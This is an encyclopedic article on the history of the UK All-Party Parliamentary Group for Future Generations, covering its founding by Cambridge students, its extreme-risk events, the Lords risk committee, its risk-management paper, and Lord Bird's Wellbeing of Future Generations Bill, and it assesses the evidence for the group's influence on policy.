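# The UK All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations and its record on extreme risks

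## How Cambridge students founded the group, 2017 to early 2019

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations is an informal cross-party group in the UK Parliament. Its members are MPs and peers who want government to take more account of people who will live decades or centuries from now. Students at the University of Cambridge founded it in October 2017 with help from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The group lapsed in 2024 and returned in late 2025.

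Much of the group's work has concerned extreme risks, which could cause very great harm, up to global catastrophe. The most serious are existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The group's *Aims* lists such risks with climate change and public health trends as subjects that politicians neglect in favour of urgent business.

The group's achievements matter particularly to donors because charities interested in extreme risks paid its staff from 2019, and Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to give, once recommended it. Giving What We Can relied on research by Founders Pledge, another adviser to donors, which credited the group with "a concrete preliminary impact on UK policymaking". Most of the evidence on whether the group had that impact comes from its own staff.

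### What an APPG can do

All-Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs) appear on a parliamentary register and elect officers every year, but sources differ on how official that makes them. In a 2020 impact report, staff of the APPG for Future Generations wrote that APPGs have a formal status but no formal powers or funding. Parallel Parliament's *Environment APPG* page carries the standard notice that they have "no official status within Parliament". The disagreement is mostly about wording, since registration gives an APPG no authority.

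An APPG must hold events and keep a list of members. It may also brief those members, campaign, and run what it calls inquiries. The word "inquiries" can mislead, because an APPG can only ask people to appear or hand over documents, whereas a select committee, an official body of MPs or peers, can order them to, and the government replies to its reports. The group's web page for its 2018 meeting on *Infrastructure Resilience and Black Sky Hazards* lists the two speakers under "Witnesses", although they were guests.

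An APPG cannot make law. Its members can propose bills, table amendments and vote, but only as individual MPs and peers. A Secretariat of people from outside Parliament does the daily work of running events, doing research and managing the membership list, usually with funding from charities or companies. The group's staff acknowledged that "any direct impact we have on the world is through" the parliamentarians.

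### The paper behind the group

The idea came from a research project by three members of the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society, a student society that CSER had helped to start in 2016. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan 2024, a reprint of their 2017 paper) begins by arguing that governments will tend to do too little to prevent global catastrophes, whichever party is in power. Governments attend mostly to the short term, and a country that spends money on prevention bears the cost itself, while the benefit spreads across the world and goes largely to people not yet born, who cannot vote.

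The argument also depends on the moral premise that the interests of future people matter, which the three took as given. They noted the best-known philosophical difficulty, that present choices affect who will exist later and how many people there will be, and then discussed institutions.

They compared six bodies that other governments and parliaments had set up, and judged each one's success by whether it had influenced decisions, improved public and political discussion, and survived.

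| Country | Body and dates | Main powers | What Jones and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Committee for the Future, 1993– | Research and advice | Real influence on parliament's agenda; the longest-lived of the six |
| Hungary | Commissioner for Future Generations, 2008–2012 | Investigation of complaints, legal enforcement | Over 200 substantive cases a year, then deep cuts to powers and budget |
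| Israel | Commission for Future Generations, 2001–2006 | Proposing bills, an effective veto | Members of parliament resented its authority; no second commissioner |
| Scotland | Future Forum, 2005– | Research and education | More than 100 events in five years, with an effect on policy that is hard to assess |
| Singapore | Centre for Strategic Futures, 2009– | Research and training for officials | Broad success, in a country with one ruling party for half a century |
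| Wales | Commissioner for Future Generations, 2016– | Recommendations that public bodies must follow | Too new to judge |

Jones and colleagues concluded from this that politicians soon got rid of the bodies with real power, and that the bodies politicians tolerated were too weak to bring about the changes future generations would need. They put feasibility first, on the view that "a small step forward is better than no step at all".

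They therefore made an APPG the first of their seven recommendations. It needed only ten interested parliamentarians, and it would build support across parties and give charities and researchers access to Parliament. They suggested that CSER or the Future of Humanity Institute, a similar centre at Oxford, might support it. They intended the political momentum to lead later to a formal joint committee of MPs and peers, modelled on Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which would check every government bill against the interests of future generations. The committee had to wait because creating it would require a change to Parliament's standing orders.

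Their other proposals were:

- a legal duty to describe a government bill's long-term risks in its explanatory note
- an expert advisory panel drawn from research institutes and think tanks
- rights for future generations in any British Bill of Rights
- an explicit instruction that any new institution consider existential risks from technology
- a civil society campaign to build cross-party support

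The demand about technology addressed a gap in the comparison, where only Israel's commission had a mandate covering dangers from new technology, such as genetic engineering. Jones and colleagues rejected some bolder ideas, including the philosopher Rupert Read's plan for a third house of Parliament whose members would be chosen by lot from the public and could veto laws. They expected it to end as the Israeli veto had. They also rejected some softer ideas, including an annual debate on future generations, which they feared would be a token gesture that bred complacency.

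The six cases are fair evidence against asking for a veto, but much weaker evidence that an APPG would work, because none of them was an APPG. Finland's committee comes closest, since it consists of parliamentarians and cannot block anything. But it is a permanent committee of the Finnish parliament, and it responds to a report on the country's future that the prime minister commissions every four years. An APPG has no such fixed role in government. The Scottish case also suggested that a body that mainly runs events may struggle to show that they changed anything.

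### Founding and launch

The group registered in October 2017. According to CSER, members at the inaugural meeting elected Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, as chair and Bambos Charalambous, another Labour MP, as vice chair. The other officers were the Conservative MP Cheryl Gillan and Lord Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had co-founded CSER and sat in the Lords without a party. Rees told the meeting that most children born now would live into the 22nd century. Simon Beard, a CSER researcher, spoke about how hard it is to regulate technologies such as AI early on, when their potential is unclear but their course is still easy to influence.

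Sam Hilton, who later ran the Secretariat, credits two students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, with founding the group (*A little bit of funding goes a long way*, 2021). Stokes and Jones coordinated the work at first. CSER hosted the Secretariat because it wanted better discussion in Parliament of future generations "and hence existential risk".

The group launched publicly three months later, in Parliament on 22 January 2018. Accounts that date the group to 2018 count from this launch. By then, according to CSER, seventeen other MPs and peers had joined Zeichner. In a Huffington Post passage that CSER reproduced, the students wrote that the group would "focus on extreme technological risks affecting the long-long term".

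Angus Hanton, co-founder of the Intergenerational Foundation, a charity that campaigns on fairness between generations, attended the launch. His account, *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations*, describes speeches that were at odds with the founders' plan. Rees thought that change was unlikely to begin with politicians and would need a large public movement, as gay rights and racial equality had. David Runciman, who headed Cambridge's politics department, doubted that consensus would bring about change. He argued that democracy gives power to people alive now and that the most important decisions are always contentious, so a cause that looks for agreement gets drowned out. This was a serious objection to an APPG, which relies on agreement between parties. Hanton also noticed that nobody mentioned housing, pensions or public debt, which divide generations already alive.

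By April the Secretariat had plans for a year of talks, roundtables, networking and briefings on catastrophic risks. It had also informally supported a proposal for a House of Lords committee on future generations, according to *All parties for tomorrow* (2018) by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD), the charity behind the proposal.

### The events on technological risk

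The group's main activity in 2018 was a series of meetings called "Managing Technological Risk". The first, on 5 June, covered "black sky" events, which are long power cuts over a wide area. Lord Toby Harris, who coordinated UK work for a council on the resilience of the electricity system, listed possible causes, including terrorism, cyber-attack, storms and solar flares. According to CSER, he then described the consequences. Mobile phone masts have batteries that last a few hours, sewage pumps seldom have a protected supply, and hospitals with their own generators still depend on water and transport services that have no generators. Julius Weitzdörfer of CSER proposed remedies, including renewing the contract for the European satellites that warn of solar flares and continuing to work with the EU on shared electricity grids.

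The AI meeting, "How do we make AI safe for humans?", followed on Thursday 19 July 2018. The group held it jointly with the APPG on Artificial Intelligence, and Rees chaired it. The group's own page misdates it to July 2017, before the group existed. The four speakers disagreed about what there was to fear.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had advised the Obama White House, expected AI to remain "narrow", with each system good at one kind of task, and to improve steadily rather than in a sudden "intelligence explosion". According to CSER's report of the talk, he told policymakers to worry about people, who might lose control by building systems too complex to understand or secure, attack one another with autonomous weapons and cyber warfare, or use AI for surveillance and social control. He also warned that many workers would fail to keep up with a changing labour market.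 He advised policymakers to experiment with policy while the problems were still growing slowly. The general-purpose language models of the following years are evidence against his forecast of narrow systems, but much less so against his list of dangers.

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, also doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely, but for a different reason. In the text of the talk, Bryson (2018) describes intelligence as computation, a physical process that takes time, space and energy. Finding a good plan means searching through possible ones, and their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 100 possible actions, for example, there are 10,000 two-step plans. Bryson argued that no algorithm can avoid this problem, so the real threat was inequality rather than an all-knowing machine. AI makes workers easier to replace, which lowers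 wages for many of them. Bryson preferred higher minimum wages and better employment conditions to a basic income. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* includes another recommendation from the talk, that the law should keep companies liable for their AI products even when they cannot predict what their systems do.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed with both. He said there was a very real chance that a general AI superior to humans would emerge within a few decades. Such systems were "virtually certain" to harm humanity eventually if people could not control them, he said, and research on the problem had far too little money. He also warned of an arms race between countries or companies, and said that people could unknowingly commit atrocities against digital minds because nobody had criteria for deciding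 when one might deserve moral protection.

Bryson would have liked to reply, and objected in a note under the talk to Bostrom's use of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a case of exponential progress. Bryson argued that improvement at Go had been linear and that observers could have predicted to within a few months when machines would overtake people. Bryson added that the claim that researchers had taken AI safety seriously for only about five years "drives me insane", because engineers had worked on software safety for decades. The dispute matters for policy because, if AI safety is a branch of systems engineering, existing rules on liability and testing already cover much of it. But Bostrom was worried about systems more capable than the people overseeing them, and systems engineers had little experience of those.

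Shahar Avin of CSER came closest to giving legislators a plan, saying that governments could act on algorithms, hardware, data and talent. Avin said rules on algorithms would probably fail because ideas spread. Hardware was far easier to regulate because computing power is concentrated in certain countries, but governments first needed to know who was using it and for what. Data was already a subject of political debate. Governments were most familiar with talent, meaning how a country educates, employs and monitors AI engineers. The UK had an advantage in talent but could lose it if its engineers moved abroad. None of the four speakers proposed a bill or an amendment, and Rees is the only parliamentarian named in CSER's account.

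CSER also announced further meetings on biotechnology, environmental resources and nuclear risk, and the website of the APPG for Future Generations lists all three as past events. Only the biotechnology meeting has a detailed record, and sources disagree on its date. It probably took place on Tuesday 27 November 2018, the most precise date available, which is given in the APPG's *Bio-Technologies and Pandemics*. The events list gives September 2018, and CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* entry gives November 2019.

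Speakers at that meeting discussed whether the UK was ready for a pandemic, about a year before the first cases of COVID-19. Piers Millett of the Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that researchers could now design vaccines within days, but that the UK, unlike the United States, had no general legal protection for companies whose unlicensed treatments doctors used in an emergency. He also wanted the UK to have a person or agency to whom scientists could report worries about a colleague's dangerous work. Catherine Rhodes, CSER's executive director, was concerned about trust. She said that most people did not know a national pandemic plan existed, and that measures such as extra mortuary space would look like failure if they came as a surprise. David Heymann of the think tank Chatham House praised the government's global health strategy as a model for other countries.

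The events list is the only evidence for the other two meetings, "Environmental Resource Management for Future Generations" in November and "Nuclear Risks and Global Governance" in December. Both very likely took place, but the months are less certain because of the list's error about the pandemics meeting.

Three of the nine speakers at the three meetings with a detailed record worked at CSER, and two at the Future of Humanity Institute. The students' paper had suggested both centres as supporters. The series gave existential risk researchers a platform in Parliament, but staff of the APPG for Future Generations later wrote that by March 2019 events were happening about every three months, with plenty of outside guests and few parliamentarians. The group had 23 members, only five more than at its launch fourteen months earlier.

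Hilton wrote that description in 2020, after a year of running the group, and a low starting point made what followed look better. But the membership figures are specific, and volunteers had done all the work until then. The group did have good relations with a few parliamentarians, chiefly Charalambous, who had become chair, and Lord Bird, the co-chair, who was planning a bill on future generations. It had also found grants for one full-time post, which Hilton and Caroline Baylon began to share that month.

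## The inquiry, the Lords committee and the risk paper, 2019 to 2021

Hilton and Baylon took over with about £30,000 in grants. Hilton had worked in the civil service and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how people can do the most good with their money and time. Baylon's background was in defence, foresight and think tanks. Hilton worked four days a week for the group, and Baylon worked one day a week alongside another full-time job. In spring 2020 they hired Natasha Brian to a full-time junior role.

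Their plan was for the Secretariat to research policies, build up the membership and support campaigns, and for sympathetic parliamentarians then to press for policy changes. The staff described the results in two reports, Hilton's *APPG on Future Generations impact report* (2020), posted online under the name weeatquince, and Brian and Hilton's *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (2021).

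| | March 2019 to May 2020 | June 2020 to June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About £38,000 | About £63,500 |
| Paid staff, full-time equivalent | About 1 | 1.7 |
| Events | 11 | 13 |
| Members | 23, rising to 75 by April 2020 | 80, rising to 108 |
| Funders | Centre for Effective Altruism, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Long-Term Future Fund, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Long-Term Future Fund, Survival and Flourishing Fund |

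The group ran on small sums, partly because its staff were paid little. Hilton estimated that the first fifteen months would have cost about £80,000 at the salaries the two could have earned elsewhere. Money was short at the start of 2021. Hilton had failed to raise enough for more policy research and had cut down to about a day a week. By June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $250,000 and Effective Altruism Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, over $60,000.

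Much of the group's money came from people worried about existential risk, and the staff knew they had to bear this in mind. The group's *Future Generations Strategy 2020-21* (2020) called existential risk important but "not our sole focus", and described a general shift towards long-term thinking as "a stepping stone to a focus on existential risk". That reasoning allowed the staff to spend a quarter of their time on Lord Bird's bill on future generations, which was not mainly about catastrophes.

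By June 2021 the group's membership list included 7.5% of all MPs and peers, against a target of 10%, but joining carried no obligations. Brian and Hilton counted seven MPs as highly engaged, which is probably a better guide to what the group could do. Attendance at the annual meeting rose from eight parliamentarians in 2019 to more than 50 in February 2020. But Hilton's 2020 report also lists 14 MPs and 37 peers at a launch for Bird's bill that month. This was very likely the same event, so the bill may have drawn most of those who attended.

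### The inquiry into long-term thinking

In its first fifteen months, the Secretariat spent about a fifth of its time on an inquiry into long-termism, which here means giving weight to the distant future when making policy. Charalambous, who chaired it, announced the public sessions in *We must look to the long-term*, an article for PoliticsHome. A Lords committee had concluded in 2019 that successive governments had failed to plan for the long term. The inquiry would look for both good practice and failures, and recommend changes.

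The first evidence session, on 10 March 2020, covered the civil service. The witnesses were Lord Kerslake, a former head of the civil service; Sir David King, a former government chief scientific adviser; and Emma Norris of the Institute for Government, a think tank. Later witnesses included the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, a former UK ambassador to NATO, the economist Angus Deaton and Michael Marmot, who studies health inequalities.

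The group then called for written evidence for its *Inquiry into Long-Termism Into Policymaking*, with a deadline of 1 March 2021. It asked how far a lack of long-term thinking was a problem, what caused it, which cases had gone well or badly, and how to do better. Respondents included the Carnegie UK Trust, a charity. Five MPs and four peers sat on the steering committee in 2020, though the group's website later gave the number of peers as three.

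Hilton expected the finished work to have an impact in the same "ball-park" as a well-known report on the malicious use of AI that CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute had helped to write. The Secretariat planned to publish in early 2021, then extended the inquiry to hear more speakers and never finished it. The group's *Our research* page still described the inquiry as "Ongoing" in November 2025. A month later Hilton wrote, in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025), that a nearly final draft existed but was now dated and needed rewriting. Baylon planned to return to it within a few months. Web searches have found no published version since.

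This was the group's clearest failure in these years. The Secretariat had hoped that the inquiry would lead to a Commons debate, national press coverage, a meeting with the Cabinet Office and at least one change in government policy. Brian and Hilton recorded all four targets as missed. However, eight MPs and 17 peers had attended at least one session by mid-2020, and some of the evidence went into the Secretariat's paper on risk management, which was published.

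### The Lords risk committee

The group's first claim to real influence concerns a House of Lords committee. Each year the Lords sets up a few special inquiry committees, each of which studies one subject for about a year. Rees proposed one on how the UK assesses and plans for risks. Hilton's 2020 report credits the proposal's success to the group, "working with Lord Rees" and with the support of 16 other members.

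The House of Lords Liaison Committee, which chooses the subjects, shortlisted the proposal on 17 June 2020 (*Decisions document*, 2020). Rees argued for it in person on 13 July, and the transcript is published as the committee's *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020). He began with an error in the 2017 National Risk Register, the public version of the government's assessment of major risks, in which the government had estimated that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people. He then listed other dangers that governments neglected because they had not yet happened on a large scale, including failures of the electricity grid, cyber-attacks, engineered diseases and releases of radiation, but he did not mention AI.

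Rees argued for more spending by comparing it to insurance. He said that multiplying the probability of such a disaster by its cost gave a sensible premium of billions or tens of billions of pounds, and that current spending was "peanuts in comparison". The members were mostly worried about overlap with other inquiries. Earl Howe, the government's deputy leader in the Lords, advised Rees to leave out COVID-19, and Rees agreed to concentrate on questions common to all disasters.

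Parallel Parliament (2020) records that on 29 July the Liaison Committee asked the House to approve two inquiries, this one and another on sport and recreation. It did not select a shortlisted proposal on net zero emissions in that round. The Lords appointed the inquiry's committee on 15 October. Hilton's 2025 review dates the committee's confirmation to April 2020, which must be a mistake, because the proposal had not been shortlisted by then.

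The Secretariat's staff probably improved Rees's proposal for an inquiry and widened support for it, but it is much harder to know whether he would have made it without them. Hilton argued in 2020 that nobody else was calling for such an inquiry, and later told the committee itself that he had been "working for Lord Rees on advocating" for it. His account is plausible and fits the group's plan of working through parliamentarians. But Rees told the Liaison Committee that 21 peers were interested and did not mention the group. He had also been writing about catastrophes for many years, and he made his pitch four months into a pandemic.

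Hilton also expected the committee to follow the group's agenda "to a reasonable degree". The committee's official remit was more ordinary than Rees's pitch. UK Parliament's *Lords Committee to consider hazardous risks to the United Kingdom* (2020) gives flooding, heatwaves and pandemics as examples of what the committee would study.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had an unusually strong position in the inquiry. Rees and Lord Browne, a CSER research affiliate, sat on the committee, and CSER also supplied two witnesses, Catherine Rhodes on biosecurity and Simon Beard on technological risk. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues urged the committee to ensure that the government's system could handle global catastrophes, which they said researchers often define as killing more than 10 million people, or a tenth of humanity. Hilton's evidence set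 a far lower threshold for an "extreme risk", at thousands of deaths.

Avin and colleagues analysed a global catastrophe in three parts: a vital system that breaks down, a way for the damage to spread across the world, and a failure to stop it. A new disease, for instance, becomes a global catastrophe if it kills a large share of its hosts, spreads through travel, and is not contained. On this analysis, governments can reduce many risks at once by strengthening systems everyone relies on, such as food and power, instead of preparing for each hazard separately.

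They also recommended that the UK take an early lead on international limits to military AI, especially where it might affect nuclear weapons. They said the UK should fund regulation and auditing to hold developers of new technologies to account, and act soon on international governance of AI, while countries were still settling the norms.

The committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks: Building a Resilient Society* in December 2021. Research Professional News' *Lords committee says UK should become better at anticipating* reported that it judged the UK's system "deficient and too inflexible to provide the protection the nation needs". The peers blamed centralised and secretive risk assessment, according to a notice reprinted by Wired-Gov. They also found that the UK was poorly prepared for unlikely but very damaging disasters. Airmic, an association of risk managers, quoted their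 call for a "whole of society approach", in which central government would involve everyone else in planning. Their proposals included a public brochure every two years on how to prepare for an emergency, described in Professional Security's *Pandemic risk report*.

In UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the committee, contrasted the official forecast of up to 100 deaths with the more than 140,000 people who had died. Rees had used the same forecast. Hilton and Baylon had too, but it was a public number and an obvious one to quote, so the overlap is poor evidence that the committee took its argument from them.

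AI seems to have been a minor subject in the committee's report. Science Media Centre's *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, written for a press briefing with three committee members, lists pandemics, biological threats, climate change and space weather as the report's examples. One member told the Lords in January 2023 that he had joined the committee hoping to grapple with existential risks, particularly from technologies such as AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). Rees said in the same debate that the country was "still in denial about a whole raft of newly emergent mega-threats".

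The government replied in March 2022 and, according to Hilton's 2025 review, "responded positively to many of the suggestions". In 2020 Hilton had hoped the government would also act on the committee's recommendations, citing Benton and Russell's finding that governments carry out about 40% of select committee recommendations. That finding was about House of Commons committees, so it is only a rough guide to a temporary Lords committee.

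### The risk paper

Hilton and Baylon were writing a paper on the same subject while the Secretariat was helping Rees. CSER published the paper, *Risk management in the UK*, on 12 November 2020, and the group launched it for parliamentarians in February 2021. Charalambous and the Conservative MP Graham Stuart wrote forewords. Extra money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research.

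The paper draws on interviews with twelve current and former civil servants from bodies including the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence and Public Health England. Most of the interviews took place in 2019, before COVID-19, so the officials' worries were not just hindsight. Hilton acknowledged, however, that pandemic planning was chosen as the main example with hindsight.

Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* restated and updated the argument for the Lords committee in February 2021. The UK had prepared for influenza and little else. The health department's 2011 pandemic strategy considered closing schools and isolating the sick but did not discuss lockdowns. Hilton traced this to faults in the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's internal assessment of major risks.

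One fault was the "reasonable worst-case scenario" that officials write for each risk. The 2020 register defined it as the worst plausible form of a risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. Hilton suspected that officials were instead choosing scenarios that government could reasonably prepare for. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson had told MPs in 2011 that the real worst case was a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those who caught it. But this was "almost unpreparable for", so planners used the Spanish flu of 1918. That scenario may be fair for planning a hospital's workload, but it is misleading if officials also use it to measure the size of the risk and rank it against others, as Hilton said they did.

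The scoring system made large disasters look smaller too. Officials scored the impact of each risk from 1 to 5, with each step several times worse than the last, and anything that killed more than 1,000 people or cost more than £10 billion scored 5. Hilton calculated that if the scale had continued in the same pattern, COVID-19 would have scored 7 or 8 and the 2008 financial crisis 7. The chart would have shown both at the same level as a disaster a hundred times smaller.

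Hilton's other main complaint was that in 2019 officials had cut the assessment's forward look from five years to two. This excluded dangers that were unlikely at the time but growing, such as those from new technologies, and was too short for risks like flooding, because defences take years to build. Officials also left out anything they thought would happen less than about once in 100,000 years. Hilton objected that nobody can estimate the odds of unfamiliar risks well enough to know whether they fall below that threshold. Officials also relied too much on recent events, adding volcanic ash only after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although there was good evidence of a severe eruption in the 1780s.

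Hilton still thought the UK's system better than most countries', and praised the plan for the Thames Estuary, which can adapt to different rates of sea level rise. The main proposals were:

- an independent Chief Risk Officer for government, with staff to oversee risk assessment
- an outside opinion on the whole assessment, which the Swiss government gets from a research institute
- two scenarios for each risk, one assuming no precautions, for comparing risks, and one showing the danger left after precautions
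- more attention to where the country is vulnerable, and less to uncertain estimates of likelihood
- wider use of exercises in which people look for holes in a plan
- training for civil servants in handling uncertainty

### The promise in the Integrated Review

In March 2021 the government published its Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy, which promised "to review our approach to risk assessment". Brian and Hilton claimed this as one of the group's two policy successes that year.

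They had several pieces of evidence. In November 2020 Cabinet Office staff had sent an unpublished email promising a review of the assessment's methods and saying the team responsible would "be in touch". Nine MPs, one of them a minister attending in a personal capacity, came to the February launch with 14 peers and two senior civil servants who worked on the subject. Someone had apparently passed the paper to John Bew, who led the Integrated Review. Afterwards the Deputy National Security Adviser wrote to thank Hilton, saying his work had contributed to the review.

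This is better evidence than most small campaigns can offer, and the letter in particular makes it likely that officials read the paper and found it useful. But it does not prove that the paper caused the promise. The launch came after the email, so it shows interest in an idea officials had already accepted. The email came in the same month as the paper, which is very fast for a policy change unless officials had seen a draft or were planning a review anyway. The letter, as Brian and Hilton describe it, credits Hilton with contributing to a very large document, not with this particular promise.

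Earl Howe's remarks in July 2020, four months before the paper came out, add to the doubt. He told the Liaison Committee that the Integrated Review "will look at the risk assessment process". The Secretariat had been talking to officials since 2019, so it could have had some influence before then. But the simplest reading is that the government already planned to examine the subject, as one would expect during a pandemic that its risk register had underestimated. Brian and Hilton admitted there was "a decent chance this change would have happened anyway", because success had come so easily. They also knew of one other paper recommending such a review, and acknowledged help from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks formerly called Alpenglow.

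### Food, "Future Proof" and AI

Two more publications followed in June 2021. One was a paper on food security by Hilton and Sahil Shah, a specialist who worked with ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Hilton had already told the Lords committee that the government's internal assessment recognised food shortages as a likely result of several different disasters, but that the public register left them out. As a result, he said, households and businesses had no warning to prepare.

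The other publication was "Future Proof", a report on the UK's resilience to extreme risks. Hilton was a contributing author, and the group held a launch for it. Brian and Hilton wrote that its ideas became the basis of much of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's campaigning. They also thought Penny Mordaunt, a Cabinet Office minister, had borrowed its main themes for a speech opening a consultation on national resilience. They did not count the speech as a success because they had no evidence that their work was the cause.

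Little of the Secretariat's work on AI was public. In 2020 Hilton listed AI and autonomous weapons among the subjects of short, unpublished studies, and said he had examined the regulation of new technology in more depth. He also advised civil servants working on AI policy. They found this useful, according to a survey by the Secretariat, but he did not say what the advice was or whether anyone acted on it. The criticism of two-year horizons also applied to AI, since a government that looks only two years ahead will miss most of what a new technology might do.

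The neglect of AI was partly deliberate. Introducing the 2020 report to an effective altruist audience, Hilton wrote that he was "unconvinced" the movement had chosen the right policy subjects. Many of its members thought that the best programmers should work on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hilton argued that even if they were right, people with a talent for policy would not necessarily do more good on AI than on resilience, economics, the design of institutions, nuclear weapons or climate change. His reasoning is sound, because a shortage of programmers in one field is little evidence of where a former civil servant would be most useful. But it does not show that the other subjects were better choices, and Hilton left that comparison for a later post.

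## The campaigns for future generations laws in Westminster and Scotland

Lord Bird's bill grew out of his work on homelessness. He had founded The Big Issue, a magazine that homeless people sell, and wanted to stop governments from creating problems for later generations. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020), he gave the closure of mental hospitals in the 1980s as an example. He said the hospitals were horrible, but that ministers put so little in their place that many of the people who needed them ended up on the streets.

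Bird's was a private member's bill, which is one brought by a parliamentarian who is not a minister. Few of these become law.

### What the bill would have done

Bird readily acknowledged that he took the idea from Wales. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales, and at first covered 44 public bodies, including the national library. Each body must publish objectives that serve the goals, and must consider the long term and try to prevent problems. A commissioner advises the bodies but has little power to make them change course.

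Bird's version would have created:

- national wellbeing goals, set by ministers after a public consultation
- a duty on public bodies to pursue objectives that served those goals
- impact assessments showing how decisions would affect future generations
- accounts of how much public bodies spent on preventing problems
- a UK commissioner for future generations, which became a commission of several people in the 2021 version
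- a joint committee of MPs and peers on future generations

Jones and colleagues had hoped the group would eventually lead to something close to the joint committee. The 2021 version also gave every government department a minister responsible for future generations and allowed enforcement through the High Court. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, who had chaired a commission on justice in Wales, welcomed the enforcement powers because the Welsh duties were perhaps too vague to enforce. But in Jones and colleagues' comparison, politicians had soon taken away powers of this kind.

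The provision closest to the group's work on extreme risks required a government report looking at least 25 years ahead, far beyond the two-year limit that Hilton had criticised. In the 2021 version, the report had to cover unlikely but severe risks, global risks and risks that might emerge or grow, along with each department's plans for dealing with them. Hilton described this provision as his biggest contribution to the draft. Staff at CSER had advised him to write "global risks" instead of "existential risks", so "existential risks" appears only in the explanatory notes.

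The Lords discussed AI only briefly when they debated the bill in March 2020. Lord Howarth included it in a long list of existential risks, and Lord Giddens said that the course of AI was essentially unknown, which he took as a reason to plan further ahead. Rees asked for a risk register with a longer horizon. He and Lord Whitty also criticised the Treasury's discount rate, the percentage by which officials reduce the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed. At the 3.5% that Whitty cited, a benefit worth £1,000 in 20 years counts as about £500 today. The discount rate affects almost every large public investment, but the bill did not change it.

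### Four attempts in Parliament

Bird's campaign produced three bills in the Lords and one in the Commons.

| Introduced | Progress | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, Lords | Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb introduced it on Bird's behalf | No further progress before the December 2019 election |
| January 2020, Lords | Second reading, the main debate on principle, on 13 March 2020 | Ran out of time when the session ended in 2021 |
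| May 2021, Lords | Passed the Lords on 4 February 2022 | Lapsed in the Commons when the session ended in April 2022 |
| June 2021, Commons | Simon Fell, a Conservative MP, introduced it | Lapsed in April 2022 |

Bird's office and The Big Issue led the campaign, called Today for Tomorrow. By its staff's account, the Secretariat helped with the first draft, helped redraft it for a Conservative Parliament, made the introduction to Fell, and organised events. The 2021 version dropped the duties on companies, which fits the aim of winning over Conservatives. Baroness Brady, a Conservative peer, had warned in 2020 that compulsory company reports would add paperwork without changing behaviour.

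Hilton wrote that Bird's staff had done most of the drafting, using the Welsh Act as a template and copying from other bills, and that Hilton had never been in charge. When the bill passed the Lords, Bird called the group "sterling" but said his own office had "led me on this", according to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021). As co-chair, Bird was not a neutral witness, but his account supports the modest claim that the group usefully helped a campaign that others led.

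### Objections in the Lords

Most of the 36 people who spoke at the second reading in June 2021 supported the bill's aims. Lord Moylan, a Conservative, called it "a bad Bill" and anti-democratic, because it would set up bodies to stop people from voting for what they wanted. He also denied that society neglected the future, arguing that earlier generations had built sewers and bridges, and that private investors had built railways that needed a century of use to pay off. Bird replied that the state had later had to rescue the railways, though he gave the date of their nationalisation as 1936 instead of 1948.

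Lord Flight, another Conservative, thought that a bill with 44 clauses tried to control too much, and that the biggest shocks, such as COVID-19, came without warning. Lord Bourne, from the same party, gave a counterexample to the second point. In October 2016, a government exercise simulating a flu pandemic found a shortage of ventilators, but nobody acted on the finding.

Lord Lilley, also a Conservative, said that no Parliament could bind its successors and that concern for the future could hurt people who were poor now. He argued that climate policy made poor countries pay more for energy to help descendants who, even on the economist Nicholas Stern's most pessimistic assumptions, would be six times richer. This argument assumes that future people will be richer, so it is a weak objection to measures to prevent a catastrophe that would leave them poorer or dead.

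The government shared the bill's aims but rejected its methods. Lord True, the Cabinet Office minister who answered both debates, said in 2021 that ministers should create a new public body only where there was a clear need and no alternative. He argued that members of the proposed commission, who would serve for seven years, might entrench one view of the future, and that departments might leave long-term thinking to the commission. He could not see how courts would enforce the duties, and he pointed out that officials already had Treasury guidance to consider the wider social value of spending.

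Lord Brooke, a Labour supporter of the bill, predicted that the government would offer "lovely words of comfort" and find no time for it in the Commons. The bill did not become law.

### The dispute among effective altruists

In March 2022 the pseudonymous writer Larks and John Myers, who had worked on planning reform, published a critique for effective altruists. They shared the bill's goals but thought it could do serious damage if it became law.

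Their most precise example concerned the bill's central principle, that public bodies should meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". Read literally, this might forbid any cost to future people, however small, even if the benefit to people now was very large. It might also forbid a small loss of natural habitat to build something that later generations would value far more. Hilton agreed that the definition was hard to work with, but said the drafters had chosen it because the UN had introduced it in 1987 and people already knew it. Familiar wording makes a bill easier to support, but officials and judges would get no guidance from it on how to weigh costs against benefits.

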